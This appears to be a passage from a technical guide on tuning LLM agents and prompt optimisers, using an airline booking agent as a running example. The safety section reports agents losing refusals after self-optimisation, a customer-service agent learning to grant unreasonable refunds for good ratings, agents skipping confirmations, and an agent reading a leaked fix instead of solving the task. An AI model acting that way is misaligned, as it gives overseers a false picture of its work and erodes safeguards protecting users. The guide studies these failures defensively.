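A more serious limit on the ReAct ablation is that its models date from 2023 and early 2024. Newer models are trained to reason before they reply, and some evidence suggests that they need examples less. *From Harm to Help* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) found that such models became less accurate as they were given more high-quality worked solutions, but that the solutions helped when they were first turned into explicit insights. In mathematics, *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) argues that a prompt without examples can beat one with them. Both papers study single answers. *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems* (2026), which is closer to work on agents, reports that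 simple hand-written prompts with neither examples nor tools averaged 0.56 correct over its benchmarks, the same as ReAct, although tasks such as those in τ-bench cannot be done without tools.

Examples can still matter to a current agent when they show it how to use an unfamiliar tool. *DETOUR* (2026) tests a search agent that can question a second agent acting as a person's memory. Changing the examples shifted the search agent's accuracy significantly. Accuracy tended to be higher when the examples discussed the memory agent more, though the gains were modest. With a recent model, the first ablation to run is deleting all the examples, since it requires testing only one variant and may remove the burden of writing them.

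Replacing the model can also expose faults outside the prompt's advice. GPT-4o scored zero on ALFWorld under every version of the prompt because it wrote justifications before its actions, which the game could not process in that form. Editing the thoughts could not have fixed this. The researchers did not write a more tolerant parser (the code that extracts the action from the reply) because the other models had not needed one. A builder who saw only the scores would have concluded that GPT-4o could not do household chores.

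### Step limits

Strategy settings can be ablated in the same way as prompt text. For example, a step limit that suits short tasks will cut off long ones, and the trace shows when this happens. *Odysseys* (2026) gave web agents 200 long tasks, such as building a spreadsheet of ten knee surgeons in New York, with a limit of 100 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 44.5% of them and hit the limit on 39%. With 200 steps, it completed 76.5%. Qwen 3.5-9B, a small open model, did not improve with more steps. It had solved 1 of 76 hard tasks by step 100 and solved no more by step 200, switching between browser tabs without finishing any part of the task.

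When an agent hits the step limit, it is therefore worth reading the trace before raising the limit. *CLASHarness* (2026) raised the limit on computer tasks from 20 to 40 steps. Claude Opus 5 had almost never reached 20, and its pass rate rose by 1.8 points. Gemini 3.5 Flash had reached the limit in 89.2% of rounds, and its pass rate rose from 3% to 13%, but it spent many of the extra steps rereading files and repeating commands. With the 40-step limit, it cost $8.69 per solved task.

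Other experiments found a point beyond which more steps stopped helping. In *EpiBench* (2026), a benchmark of research tasks, success improved when the limit on tool calls rose from 5 to 10 and barely changed at 15. *ReflexGrad* (2025), a method that helps an agent recover from mistakes during a game, gained 20.1 points on ALFWorld with GPT-5 when its limit rose from 5 steps to 10, but only 2.2 points between 15 and 20, levelling off near 90%. *Learning from Trials and Errors* (2026) found success rates of 51.5%, 60.0% and 59.4% at 30, 50 and 100 steps, and attributes the final dip to errors that accumulate in long runs. That dip is probably too small to need an explanation, but the levelling off is typical. The useful limit was 10 in one of these experiments and over 200 in another, so a builder can't copy it from someone else's agent.

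### Reasoning effort

*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon et al., 2026) varied only the reasoning effort of eight models on four benchmarks. The models often solved more tasks in total at higher effort, but on Terminal-Bench every model failed at its highest setting on some tasks that it had solved at its lowest. GPT-5.6-sol dropped from 76 to 73 of the 89 tasks when effort went from high to extra high, losing eight and gaining five, which gives the $z$ of 0.8 from the earlier example. Repeated runs on another benchmark produced such reversals about as often as chance would, so the study does not establish that more effort makes particular tasks harder. The extra cost is much clearer. On Terminal-Bench tasks that GPT-5.6-sol solved at every setting, extra-high effort cost 2.5 times as much as low effort.

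Effort also changed how the agents worked. SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of software repairs, originally left each project's history, including the correct fix, in the agent's working folder. GPT-5.6-sol read the fix in 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high effort. When the team removed the history and restricted internet access, the model's success rate at extra-high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. Anyone comparing effort settings on the original benchmark would have attributed some repairs to careful reasoning when the agent had looked up the fix.

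The direction of the effect depends on the task and the model:

- In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), high effort raised five of six models by 2.7 to 5.7 points and lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro by 3.7. On tasks that call for initiative, Kimi passed 52% of runs at the default setting and 27% at high effort. It wrote 26% more text per run at high effort but made 54 tool calls instead of 89.
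- In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), higher effort improved task completion for both agents tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5.
- In *LOLPlay* (2026), where agents play the video game League of Legends in real time, GPT-6 Astra completed 9, 9 and 6 of 36 tasks at low, medium and high effort. Its response time more than doubled from low to high, and the game does not wait. Three tasks could still be chance.

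Sun and colleagues suggest starting at the lowest effort and retrying at the highest only if an external check finds the result wrong. With this method, GPT-5.6-sol scored 88.6% on Terminal-Bench, compared with 83.0% when it always used the highest effort, and cost 17.4% less. The comparison favours their method because it gets a second attempt whenever the grader marks the first one wrong. The method also needs a check that many agents lack, and the airline can't quietly retry after its agent has changed the wrong booking. Letting the model choose its own effort from the task description was not consistently better than choosing at random.

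### One agent or several

People also often fix in advance how work is split among agents. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, design and benchmark, keeping prompts, tools and total computing budget the same. In an independent team, the agents work alone and a program joins their answers. In a centralised team, one agent hands out the work and checks it. In a decentralised team, the agents discuss the task as equals, and a hybrid team combines a coordinator with discussion.

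On financial analysis, centralised teams scored 0.631 on average, 80.8% higher than single agents, which scored 0.349. On PlanCraft, a test of planning in the game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than the single agent, by 39% to 70%. The traces suggest that the difference depends on whether agents can usefully work in parallel. In financial analysis, one agent can read company filings while another reads the news. To craft a stone wall in PlanCraft, a single agent looks up the recipe, places the stone and crafts the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to an inventory that all of them could already see, which left the third to do the work. Across all benchmarks, teams scored an average of 0.3% lower than single agents.

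The study also offers a rule of thumb that extra agents tend to hurt once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This threshold comes from a formula fitted to the results. Leaving aside a small term for duplicated work, the benefit of more agents is proportional to $0.040 - 0.236\,P$, where $P$ is the single agent's score in standard deviations above the average. The benefit reaches zero at $P = 0.17$, a success rate of about 45%. But the 95% confidence interval for the 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so even with the 0.236 held fixed, the threshold could lie anywhere from about 0.3 standard deviations below the average to 0.7 above it.

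The rule doesn't hold on every benchmark either. On a set of office tasks, single agents scored 0.629 and decentralised teams still did 5.6% better. On Terminal-Bench, single agents scored 0.344 and centralised teams did 19.2% worse. The full formula has some predictive value, since it chose the best design for 87% of the combinations held out from the fit, where a random guess would be right 20% of the time. A builder without such a formula can start by checking whether parts of the task can proceed without each other's results. The steps of a flight change depend on one another, which is a better reason to use a single agent for the airline than that agent's 60% success rate.

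### A case from a commercial product

Fixed settings can also break an agent that already works. In early 2026 users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published that April, traces the complaints to three changes, none of which altered the model.

On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long reasoning sometimes made the program look frozen. In its tests, medium effort had given slightly lower quality and much shorter waits for most tasks. Users disagreed with the change, but most stayed on the default even after the company added notices explaining how to change it. Anthropic restored the higher setting on 7 April. On 26 March it introduced a bug that kept deleting the agent's earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for over an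 hour, which made the agent forgetful and repetitive. On 16 April it added a line to the standing instructions that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and most final replies to 100.

The new line had passed several weeks of internal tests. Anthropic's engineers found the damage only when they removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. They withdrew the line on 20 April. The broader evaluations mattered because removing a line can't reveal its effect if none of the tasks tested are affected by it.

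The changes had reached different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline. Reading traces can help here. In an independent audit, Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files and found that the agent had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first (InfoQ, 2026). Anthropic's account does not confirm all her claims, but it fits the symptoms she reported.

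### From fault to remedy

The table pairs common faults with the part to ablate first.

| What the scores or traces show | Part worth changing first |
|---|---|
| The agent handles one kind of task and collapses on another, or copies names and steps from an example | Worked examples: add one with the same sequence of actions, or delete them all if the model reasons well without them |
| A placebo in place of an instruction leaves the score unchanged | That instruction: delete it |
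| The model picks the right action, but the code or tool rejects its form | Parser or tool description |
| Rollouts reach the step limit while still making progress | Step limit: raise it |
| Rollouts reach the step limit while repeating themselves | Model, or control code that detects loops; more steps mostly add cost |
| More reasoning effort adds cost and waiting time but solves no more tasks | Reasoning effort: lower the default, and retry higher where a reliable check exists |
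| A team of agents duplicates work on steps that depend on one another | Number of agents: go back to one |
| Users report a decline that the tests do not show | Recent changes to defaults and instructions: undo them one at a time on a broader set of tasks |

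## Writing the score and dividing the tasks before optimising

Once a builder knows which part of an agent to change, a program can try out changes, but the builder must first supply a score, written feedback on failures, tasks divided into separate sets, and a limit on rollouts. Commercial tools have similar prerequisites. The workflow in Microsoft's *Agent optimizer in Foundry Agent Service overview (preview)* (2026) starts with a baseline version of the agent, a set of representative tasks and a choice of evaluators. At the end, a person reviews the candidates and decides whether to deploy one.

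### Finding out what to score

The airline's score checks only the final state of the database, so a builder who reads the traces will find failures that the score misses. The agent may change a booking before the customer has agreed, or quote the wrong price and then make the right change.

Husain and Shankar (2025) argue in *Should I stop writing prompts manually in favor of automated tools?*, an article on Hamel Husain's website, that people should write prompts by hand at first, because doing so forces them to work out what the agent should do. An optimiser raises a predefined score, so it can reduce known kinds of failure but cannot discover new ones. People also change their minds about what counts as a good answer as they read answers, which Husain and Shankar call criteria drift, so a score written early may later turn out to be wrong.

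The usual argument for automatic optimisation is that testing and rewriting prompts by hand is slow and subjective and doesn't scale. Microsoft makes this argument, though it sells the alternative. A better argument is that some optimisers also produce insights that a person can read. Agrawal and colleagues gave one part of a question-answering system a one-line prompt asking for a search query. GEPA, in which a language model reads traces and rewrites the prompt, expanded it into a page of advice, including a tip to search for the wider region when the first document covers only a single parish.

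But GEPA keeps a rewrite only if the score improves. If the model identifies a failure that the score does not measure, fixing it will not improve the score. Husain and Shankar's strongest argument is therefore about the score, and a builder can act on it without spending weeks polishing a prompt. They suggest a middle course, in which a person writes free-form notes on traces and a language model uses them to revise the prompt. They also accept that an optimiser can help with the "last mile" once good tests exist. Because of criteria drift, the builder should read traces again after the optimiser finishes.

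### Written feedback

A score of 0 shows that a rollout failed, but not why. Agrawal and colleagues therefore replace the scoring function $\mu$ with a feedback function $\mu_f$, which returns the score along with text, such as error messages, the items of a marking scheme that the answer failed, or a person's explanation of a low grade. For the airline's date error, the text could be "the tool rejected '13 March' because it accepts only dates like 2027-03-13", which is nearly the instruction missing from the prompt.

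Specific failures appear to be more useful to an optimiser than summaries. In *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave their optimiser up to three failing examples per round, each with the request, the constraints the reply had missed and the start of the reply. Scores fell by 8.8 points when they replaced these examples with a count of failures by type. The builder can therefore begin with raw traces and error messages, which require nothing extra to collect.

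If detailed feedback contains the correct result ("the customer wanted the 10:40 flight"), the optimiser may copy that result into the prompt, which then works for that request but misleads the agent on others. The tasks that supply feedback should therefore not also be used to choose the final prompt.

### Why the winning prompt looks better than it is

Suppose an optimiser writes 20 new prompts for the airline, and none is any better than the old one, so that each truly succeeds on 60% of requests. The optimiser tries each prompt on 50 tasks. The standard error of each measured success rate is $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4/50} = 0.069$, or about 7 points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best prompt will seem to have a success rate of about

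$$0.60 + 1.87 \times 0.069 \approx 0.73$$

On fresh tasks, the same prompt falls back to 60%. This error is called *selection bias*, and it is very likely to occur. Each such prompt gets 35 or more of 50 tasks right with probability 0.0955, so the probability that at least one of the 20 does is $1 - (1-0.0955)^{20} \approx 0.87$. A builder who stopped here would usually report a gain of 10 points or more that does not exist.

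Running all the prompts on the same 50 tasks reduces the bias, because every prompt is then tested on the same hard tasks. If half the tasks succeed 90% of the time and the other half 30%, the run-to-run standard error is 5.5 points, and the best of the 20 prompts will appear to succeed about 70% of the time.

The bias remains even when the prompts really do differ. Suppose the true success rates are spread around 60% with a standard deviation of 5 points. The measured rates then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.05^2 + 0.069^2} = 0.085$, and the winner will appear to succeed 76% of the time. Only a share $0.05^2/(0.05^2+0.069^2) = 0.34$ of its lead is real, so its true success rate is about 65%. Choosing the best prompt was still worthwhile, but it gained about 5 points rather than the apparent 16.

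The remedy is to divide the tasks before the optimiser runs. The airline could divide its 200 past requests like this:

| Set | Requests | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Learning tasks | 50 | The optimiser reads traces and feedback from these and writes new prompts |
| Selection tasks | 50 | The optimiser compares the scores of the candidates |
| Held-out tasks | 100 | The builder runs the old prompt and the winner, after the search has ended |

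The builder should put near-duplicates, such as two requests about the same trip, into the same set. The held-out tasks work only once, because they become selection tasks if the builder keeps adjusting the optimiser until the result improves. With 100 held-out tasks, the standard error is about 5 points, so they can expose a false gain of 13 points but cannot confirm a real gain of 5. They also cannot expose a shortcut that works on every task of the same kind.

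### Spending the rollouts

Adding tasks to the selection set makes comparisons between prompts more precise but leaves fewer rollouts for trying new ones. Liu and colleagues tested optimisers on single-answer tasks with a limit of 250 model calls. GEPA returned its starting prompt unchanged in 86% of runs, because its first pass over the selection tasks can use up the budget. Their own optimiser, BudgetAPO, returned it unchanged in 13%.

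BudgetAPO first runs the starting prompt on 16 tasks and measures the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the scores. To aim for a standard error of 10 points, it then tests each candidate on $s = (\sigma/0.10)^2$ tasks, with a minimum of 10 and a maximum of 30. For the airline, $\sigma = \sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4} = 0.49$ and $s = 24$. With two new prompts per round, each round uses 48 rollouts. A budget of 250 rollouts allows four rounds after the 16 for the first measurement and the 24 for scoring the starting prompt. When scores vary little, each test needs only 10 tasks, and the same budget allows 11 rounds.

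BudgetAPO uses the same tasks for learning and selection, whereas the airline's division keeps them separate. BudgetAPO's prompts still beat the starting prompt by an average of 4.5 points on held-out tasks. Using one set for both is therefore tolerable when rollouts are very scarce, as long as the held-out tasks stay separate.

### What happens to requirements outside the score

An optimiser selects prompts by their scores, so it does not penalise a rewrite for breaking an unscored requirement. Han and Kim (2026) measured this effect in a preregistered study, *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, fixing their hypotheses and tests before the main runs. They ran the optimisers GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad three times on each of three benchmarks.

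The largest effect was on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia passages. The starting prompt required the model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to reply with only a JSON object (a machine-readable format), cite passages in the input, keep the answer to at most 20 words, and write "UNANSWERABLE" if the evidence was missing. The optimisers received only the exact-match score, the share of answers that match the reference answer. Replies could be up to 200 tokens (text fragments) long.

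| HotpotQA, average of three runs | Starting prompt | GEPA | MIPROv2 | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match, 200-token limit | 19.3% | 53.6% | 40.6% | 51.7% |
| Replies with no readable answer, 200-token limit | 0.7% | 27.5% | 47.0% | 13.9% |
| Net rise in invalid citations, 200-token limit | | 22.3 points | 41.6 points | 10.7 points |
| Exact match, 1,024-token limit | 19.3% | 62.2% | 63.9% | 54.9% |
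| Net rise in invalid citations, 1,024-token limit | | −3.6 points | −3.3 points | −2.2 points |

With the 200-token limit, exact match rose by 21 to 34 points while citation validity fell by 10.7 to 41.6 points. Citation validity fell mainly because the new prompts led the model to write out its reasoning before the JSON object, and the limit often cut the reply off before the object appeared. Han and Kim's rules counted a reply without a readable object as breaking every content requirement. Such replies made up 98.4% of the new citation violations. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the losses disappeared, and MIPROv2 went from the lowest exact match of the three optimisers to the highest. Han and Kim ran this second analysis only after seeing the first results, but the evidence for the cause is strong, since all 1,629 unreadable replies on the two question-answering benchmarks were exactly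 200 tokens long.

One violation remained at the higher limit, where between 26% and 62% of replies put reasoning before the JSON object, compared with 3% under the starting prompt. A program that expects only JSON would fail on all of those replies. The builder has to check the replies, because reading the new prompts would probably not have revealed the problem. The key phrase of the requirement was still there in 61 of 63 cases.

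On SQuAD 2.0, another set of questions, the model became better at declining to answer when it should, so the study does not support the broader fear that optimisers weaken every unscored requirement. However, the study used one model for the task, and it tried at most ten prompts per run, so a longer search could do more damage.

### Losing refusals and safeguards

Optimising an agent can make it less safe if the score doesn't cover safety. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) used AFlow, a program that searches for better ways of chaining model calls, to improve an agent scored only on programming exercises. After 20 rounds, the agent refused 5.6% of requests for malicious code, down from 36.3%. The winning design seemed safe, since it only generated three answers and picked one, but in the case the team analysed, the picking step chose a complete, working piece of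 malicious code over a harmless imitation.

Stored lessons can have a similar effect. After a coding agent had collected strategies from three rounds of software repairs, it refused 54.4% of malicious requests, down from 99.4%. Telling it to treat the lessons only as references raised the refusal rate to 66.9%. Shao and colleagues also simulated a customer-service agent that learned from ratings. Between the 50th and 60th rounds, it received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and from then on it associated refunds with good ratings. The airline could cause the same failure by using customer satisfaction as its score.

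Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, found that the content of the lessons, not the longer prompt, caused the lost refusals. GPT-4o carried out 37% of the harmful requests in one benchmark without lessons, 51% with lessons from harmless web tasks, and 38% with neutral instructions of the same length. In a separate test with lessons gathered in advance, all seven models tested became less safe on all three benchmarks. Adding examples of refusals helped, but it also made the agents refuse harmless requests.

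*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) found that agents that rewrote their own instructions, memory or tools failed 43.9% of safety tests, while unchanged agents failed none. The contrast is partly a result of selection, because the team had searched for tests with this pattern. Across all the candidate tests generated in the search, the changed agents failed 32% and the unchanged ones 24%. These figures are better evidence, although the search was still looking for failures. After some updates, agents treated urgency or the reuse of a procedure as permission to skip a confirmation, and one rewritten tool made the removal of private details optional.

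### Making a rule a condition

Rules are safest in code that the optimiser cannot edit. The airline's tool for changing flights can itself reject basic economy tickets and require a recorded "yes" from the customer. *EvoSafeHarness* (2026), a method for evolving secure harnesses, rejects any candidate that modifies a locked component, without further testing.

Some rules need judgment, such as when to transfer a customer to a member of staff, and these need tests. Adding the results to the score with a weight is risky. Suppose the airline's score is the success rate minus half the rate of unauthorised changes. A prompt that raises success from 60% to 70% and unauthorised changes from 0 to 5% scores $0.70 - 0.025 = 0.675$, so it beats the old prompt's 0.60. A condition avoids this trade:

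$$\max_{p}\; U(p) \quad \text{subject to} \quad R_i(p) \le \alpha_i \text{ for every rule } i$$

Here $U(p)$ is the success rate of prompt $p$, $R_i(p)$ is how often it breaks rule $i$, and $\alpha_i$ is the highest rate the builder will accept.

*CAPO* (Dong, Pryzant and colleagues, 2026) presents an optimiser built around such limits. It gives each limit a weight, which it raises after a round if the best candidates exceed the limit and lowers if they are under it. The team limited transfers to staff, excess tool calls and prompt length in airline, shop and telecom tasks. CAPO met all the limits in all six combinations of two models and three kinds of task, while GEPA with a fixed equal-weight score met them all in only one. Meeting the limits can reduce task success. On the airline tasks with GPT-5.1, CAPO's prompt succeeded 45% of the time, against 55% for the starting prompt, which broke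 two of the limits. That gap is probably only two tasks, since the airline scores move in steps of 5 points. These limits concern efficiency more than safety, and Dong and colleagues note that their method does not replace hard safeguards for irreversible actions.

A few tests can easily miss a rare violation. A prompt that breaks a rule in a fraction $r$ of cases passes $n$ independent tests with probability $(1-r)^n$. If $r$ is 1%, it passes 50 tests 61% of the time and 300 tests 5% of the time. But if 20 such prompts each take 300 tests, about one will pass them all by luck, which is selection bias again. The builder should therefore test the chosen prompt on new cases. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) formally requires the chosen prompt to meet its risk limit with a stated probability.

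The tests also need to include permitted requests, because an agent that refuses everything never breaks a rule. A gate can also be so strict that nothing passes. Han and Kim tried one that rejected any candidate with a net increase in violations of any unscored requirement. On HotpotQA it rejected all 21 optimised prompts, mostly because of the cut-off replies, and in three runs it rejected the starting prompt over one or two answers that had changed by chance. Zero tolerance suits violations that are serious each time they happen, but limits on format or length violations need to allow for run-to-run variation.

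The final test should cover the whole agent, because changes that pass safety checks separately can be unsafe together. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, paired updates to different parts of an agent, such as its memory and its tools, that had each passed safety checks alone. On a set of banking tasks, 22 of 157 pairs were unsafe together, and on a broader benchmark 19 of 1,243 were. The test should also compare the agent with the original version, not just the previous one. In *HarnessX* (2026), a gate rejected any edit that broke a task the agent had already solved. Weaknesses too small for the gate to detect still built up over five accepted edits, and the score dropped by 14% after the sixth.

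Finally, a candidate can pass every test and become unsafe when the rules change. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used language models to make agents cheaper to run. Some of the new versions stored the result of a permission check instead of repeating it, which was correct until the researchers added a new way to withdraw permission. In 22 of 48 searches, the optimiser kept an unsafe program because of its old score, although its archive already contained a correct one. After retesting the archive under the new rules, it chose a program that passed the main tests in all 48 searches, though six of those programs failed further tests with new combinations of events. If every candidate fails, the agent should return to an earlier version that passes the current tests, or stop until there is one. In a separate experiment with such a fallback, the final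 programs were fully correct and cost over 43% less to run on average, not counting the cost of the tests.

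## Optimising the wording of instructions and examples

The airline now has a score, written feedback and three separate sets of past requests, so it can use a prompt optimiser to revise the wording. In every prompt optimiser, a language model proposes a new prompt, and a program tests it on some tasks and keeps it if it scores well enough. This loop repeats until the rollouts run out. Optimisers differ mainly in what the proposing model reads before it writes, and in which prompts the program keeps to build the next proposal on.

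### How the earlier optimisers propose

APE (Automatic Prompt Engineer, 2023) shows a model some solved tasks, asks it for instructions that fit them, and keeps the one with the best score. ProTeGi (2023) starts from an existing prompt. A model reads the prompt's wrong answers, describes the errors and rewrites the prompt to avoid them. OPRO (2024) asks a model for new prompts after showing it earlier prompts with their scores, a description of the task and a few examples, but not the errors.

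MIPRO (2024), now in a second version called MIPROv2, searches for worked examples as well as instructions. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A model proposes several instructions from information about the task and the program, while the optimiser collects examples that the target model has already solved. The optimiser then tries combinations of instructions and examples, using the scores so far to guess which to test next. TextGrad (2024) develops an analogy with neural network training that ProTeGi introduced. In neural network training, a gradient is a set of numbers showing how each weight should change to reduce the error. A "textual gradient" is written criticism. The program asks a model how an answer should change to earn a better grade, then how the prompt should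 change to produce such an answer, and then has it rewrite the prompt.

The analogy between textual feedback and gradients does not hold up well. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (Melcer, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of prompt optimisation for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on science questions, logic puzzles and arithmetic with made-up operators. In five of six comparisons, a single request for a better prompt did not differ significantly from the three-step version. Replacing the correct answers in the feedback with wrong ones did not significantly lower test accuracy, whereas a neural network trained on wrong answers would learn them. The team's explanation is that optimisers mostly find general advice, such as reasoning step by step or staying within the length limit, and rarely learn much from any one question. Some comparisons had only five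 runs per setting and could have missed moderate effects.

### GEPA, step by step

GEPA, an optimiser by Agrawal and colleagues, gives the model that proposes prompts whole traces, with written feedback on each. A candidate is a complete set of prompts, one for each module of the system.

1. Run the starting candidate on all the selection tasks, record its score on each, and put it in a pool.
2. Draw a candidate from the pool.
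3. Run it on a small batch of learning tasks and save the traces, scores and feedback.
4. Pick one module, taking each in turn. Show a model that module's prompt along with the traces and feedback, and have it work out which failures the prompt caused and write a new version.
5. Run the changed candidate on the same batch. If its average score is no better, discard it.
6. Otherwise, run it on all the selection tasks, record the scores and add it to the pool.
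7. Go back to step 2 until the budget is gone, then return the candidate with the best average on the selection tasks.

The small batch in step 5 saves money by rejecting bad rewrites early, but it is a crude filter. Suppose each batch has five tasks and every rollout succeeds with probability 0.6, both before and after the rewrite. The rewrite will still beat its parent about 37% of the time. With 1,000 rollouts, the airline uses 50 on the starting prompt. Each rewrite then takes 10 rollouts for the two batch runs, plus 50 more in the 37% of cases that pass, or about 29 on average. That allows 33 rewrites, compared with 19 if every rewrite went straight to the 50 selection tasks. Most of the budget still goes to the selection tasks, as it did in Agrawal and colleagues' experiments.

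### Choosing which prompt to rewrite

The obvious choice in step 2 is the candidate with the best average, but GEPA uses a different rule. Suppose that the pool contains three candidates with these scores on four selection tasks:

| Candidate | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

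For each task, GEPA lists the candidates with the top score. Task 1 gives A and C, task 2 gives A, and task 3 gives B. On task 4 all three tie at 0, so all three are listed. GEPA then removes every candidate that another one *dominates*, meaning that the other scores at least as well on every task and better on at least one. A dominates C, so GEPA removes C. B has the same average as C but stays because it solves a task that A fails. A is now on three lists (tasks 1, 2 and 4) and B on two (tasks 3 and 4), so GEPA draws A with probability 3/5 and B with probability 2/5.

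A greedy rule would draw A every time and lose whatever wording lets B solve task 3. A side effect of GEPA's rule is that tasks neither A nor B can solve make the odds more equal. Without task 4 the odds would be 2 to 1, and with 20 such tasks they would be 22 to 21.

Agrawal and colleagues compared the rules for choosing which candidate to rewrite on four benchmarks with Qwen3 8B, a small open model, and changed nothing else in the optimiser. GEPA's rule raised the average score by 12.4 points. Always rewriting the best candidate, which is similar to what TextGrad does, raised it by 6.1, and keeping the best four, as ProTeGi's beam search does, raised it by 5.1. An optional step that combines modules from two successful candidates was less reliable. It raised the score by 1.1 points with GPT-4.1 mini but lowered it by 2.5 with Qwen3 8B.

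### GEPA against reinforcement learning and MIPROv2

The main experiments cover six benchmarks. HotpotQA and HoVer require facts from several documents, and IFBench tests instruction following. PUPA tests whether a system can get help from an outside model without leaking private details. AIME-2025 and LiveBench-Math contain mathematics problems. The table gives average scores.

| Method | Qwen3 8B | GPT-4.1 mini |
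|---|---|---|
| Starting prompts | 45.2 | 53.0 |
| Reinforcement learning with GRPO | 48.9 | not tested |
| MIPROv2 | 47.8 | 58.7 |
| TextGrad | not tested | 59.1 |
| GEPA | 54.9 | 65.2 |

GEPA beat GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, by 6 points on average and by 19 on HotpotQA, but lost to it by 6 on AIME-2025. GEPA also beat MIPROv2 by about 7 points on average with either model.

The claim that GEPA needs up to 35 times fewer rollouts than GRPO comes from IFBench, where GEPA reached its best prompt after 678 rollouts and GRPO used 24,000. But GEPA's whole run took 3,593 rollouts, and nobody running the search could know at rollout 678 that no better prompt would follow. Averaged over the six benchmarks, GEPA used 3,936 rollouts, about a sixth of GRPO's. IFBench is also where GEPA improved least on the starting prompt (1.7 points), while GRPO ended below it. Agrawal and colleagues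 note that other projects train with up to hundreds of thousands of rollouts, so a longer GRPO run might have narrowed the gap. Their result is strong evidence for optimising prompts first when the model is small and the budget is limited, but weaker evidence about large models or long training.

GEPA changed the prompts a great deal. In the question-answering system mentioned earlier, the prompt for the second search was originally one line, "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." GEPA replaced it with a page of advice, which explains that the first search has already used the original question, so the new query must look for what is missing. The page warns against rephrasing the question and lists steps for building a query, such as finding a person or place that the summary mentions but the first search did not cover. It also includes an example query about the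 population of the Madeira archipelago in 2011, which probably comes from one of the learning tasks.

### A simple baseline that nearly keeps up

GEPA combines trace reading, a pool of candidates and a special selection rule, any of which might be unnecessary. Chen (2026) tested this in *Simplicity Goes Far* with DCPS, a stripped-down optimiser close to APE. DCPS shows a model a few random solved tasks, has it write a prompt, tests the prompt on some validation tasks and keeps it if it is the best so far. The model never sees a trace or an earlier prompt. The table shows the results with GPT-4.1 mini.

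| Benchmark | Starting prompts | DCPS | GEPA | DCPS rollouts | GEPA rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 36.1 | 59.0 | 65.0 | 1,020 | 6,871 |
| HoVer | 40.3 | 54.7 | 49.7 | 7,068 | 7,051 |
| IFBench | 48.1 | 51.5 | 49.8 | 620 | 3,593 |
| PUPA | 80.8 | 94.1 | 90.1 | 920 | 2,426 |
| AIME-2025 | 40.0 | 48.0 | 48.0 | 320 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 55.8 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 620 | 1,839 |
| Average | 50.2 | 61.1 | 61.1 | 1,761 | 3,936 |

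DCPS and GEPA tie on average, but DCPS used 55% fewer rollouts and cost 7.70 dollars per benchmark instead of 11.34. The tie depends on a repeated run on HoVer. Chen first ran DCPS there with 620 rollouts, got 45.7, and then repeated the run with a budget as large as GEPA's. With the original run, DCPS would average 59.6, which is 1.5 points behind GEPA but still very good for only 687 rollouts per benchmark.

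Most scores come from single runs, so small differences mean little. Scores from different papers also can't be compared directly. On AIME-2025, Qwen3 8B with the starting prompt scored 27.3 in the experiments of Agrawal and colleagues and 47.3 in Chen's, a larger gap than any optimiser's gain on that benchmark.

DCPS did best on tasks that need a clear output rule, and GEPA did best on HotpotQA and LiveBench-Math. On PUPA, DCPS wrote a general 742-character rule for removing private details, whereas GEPA's 6,074-character prompt included exceptions that it had learned from particular traces and that did not carry over to the test tasks. On HotpotQA, six times as many rollouts raised DCPS's score to 63.7, almost level with GEPA, but gave no improvement with Qwen3 8B. Traces may help locate an error in a system with several steps, though Chen's comparison cannot separate their effect from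 that of the rest of GEPA. Neither paper tests long interactive tasks with tools, where a builder would expect traces to matter most.

Chen's results also show how much the choice of validation tasks matters. When the first 15 AIME problems in the file were used for validation, the resulting prompt scored 73% on those problems and 46% on the test. With 15 random problems, the scores were 67% and 55%. On IFBench, the winning prompt for GPT-4.1 mini scored 97% on validation and 52% on the test. Selection bias can't explain that 45-point gap, since picking the best of 20 equally good prompts on 30 tasks would inflate the score by only about 17 points. The test tasks must have been harder than the validation tasks or different in kind. The airline should draw its selection tasks at random and check that they resemble the requests it expects next month.

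### Models and failures that prompts cannot fix

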